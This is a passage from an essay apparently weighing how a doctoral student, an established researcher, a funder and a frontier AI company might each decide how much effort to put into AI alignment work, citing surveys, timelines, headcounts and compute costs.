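The interviews and the pilot both took place before ChatGPT, and only 41% of the 97 researchers interviewed had heard of AI alignment. Many more will have heard of it now, and those who wanted examples from current systems have plenty. Researchers probably still need a concrete problem close to their own work.

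### Different people, different decisions

The student can find out about her own *f* more easily than almost anyone else. She could spend three months on an alignment project, show the result to people in the field and see whether they use it. If the project goes badly, she will have lost three months.

She should also consider how much time she has. If she finishes her doctorate in 2029, she will have four years before the safety leaders' median date for AI that could automate over 90% of jobs (2033) and 13 years before ESPAI's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, 2042). If she has only four years, a project that produces something useful during the doctorate is worth much more than one that prepares her for a career.

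An established machine-learning researcher has more to lose by switching, but doesn't have to switch completely. A professor who studies uncertainty in medical models could have one doctoral student investigate whether language models admit what they don't know. Failing to do so is one of the faults covered in Chen and colleagues' study. She can also supervise beginners, and at least one of the safety leaders thought the field needed experienced people most. Her *f* might be larger than the student's even if she gives alignment only a fifth of her time.

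A funder can support fifty people and justify the total expense by a few successes, so it doesn't need to know whether any one person will succeed. But it does need to know whether its money changes what people do. A grant adds nobody to the field if the recipient would have worked on alignment anyway with another funder's money. The funder also has to compare spending on salaries with spending on computing power, now that an agent can work around the clock for a year for about $35,000 plus the cost of training models. Computing power may be the better purchase for testing many fixes to a known fault, but probably not for deciding which faults to look for.

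A company that builds frontier models differs from all of them because it can move a hundred people at once and give those people access to systems that outsiders can't study. Raising the safety share at Olson's four companies from 3.4% to 10% would mean moving about 730 people, more than the entire technical field in the 2025 count. The marginal value of one researcher is a poor guide to the value of a change that large, because the last person moved would add much less than the first.

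Unlike the student, a company can also reduce the risk by delaying a model it doesn't know how to control. If its leaders believe the 10% estimates that some of their own staff give, they should compare hiring more safety staff with delaying the model.
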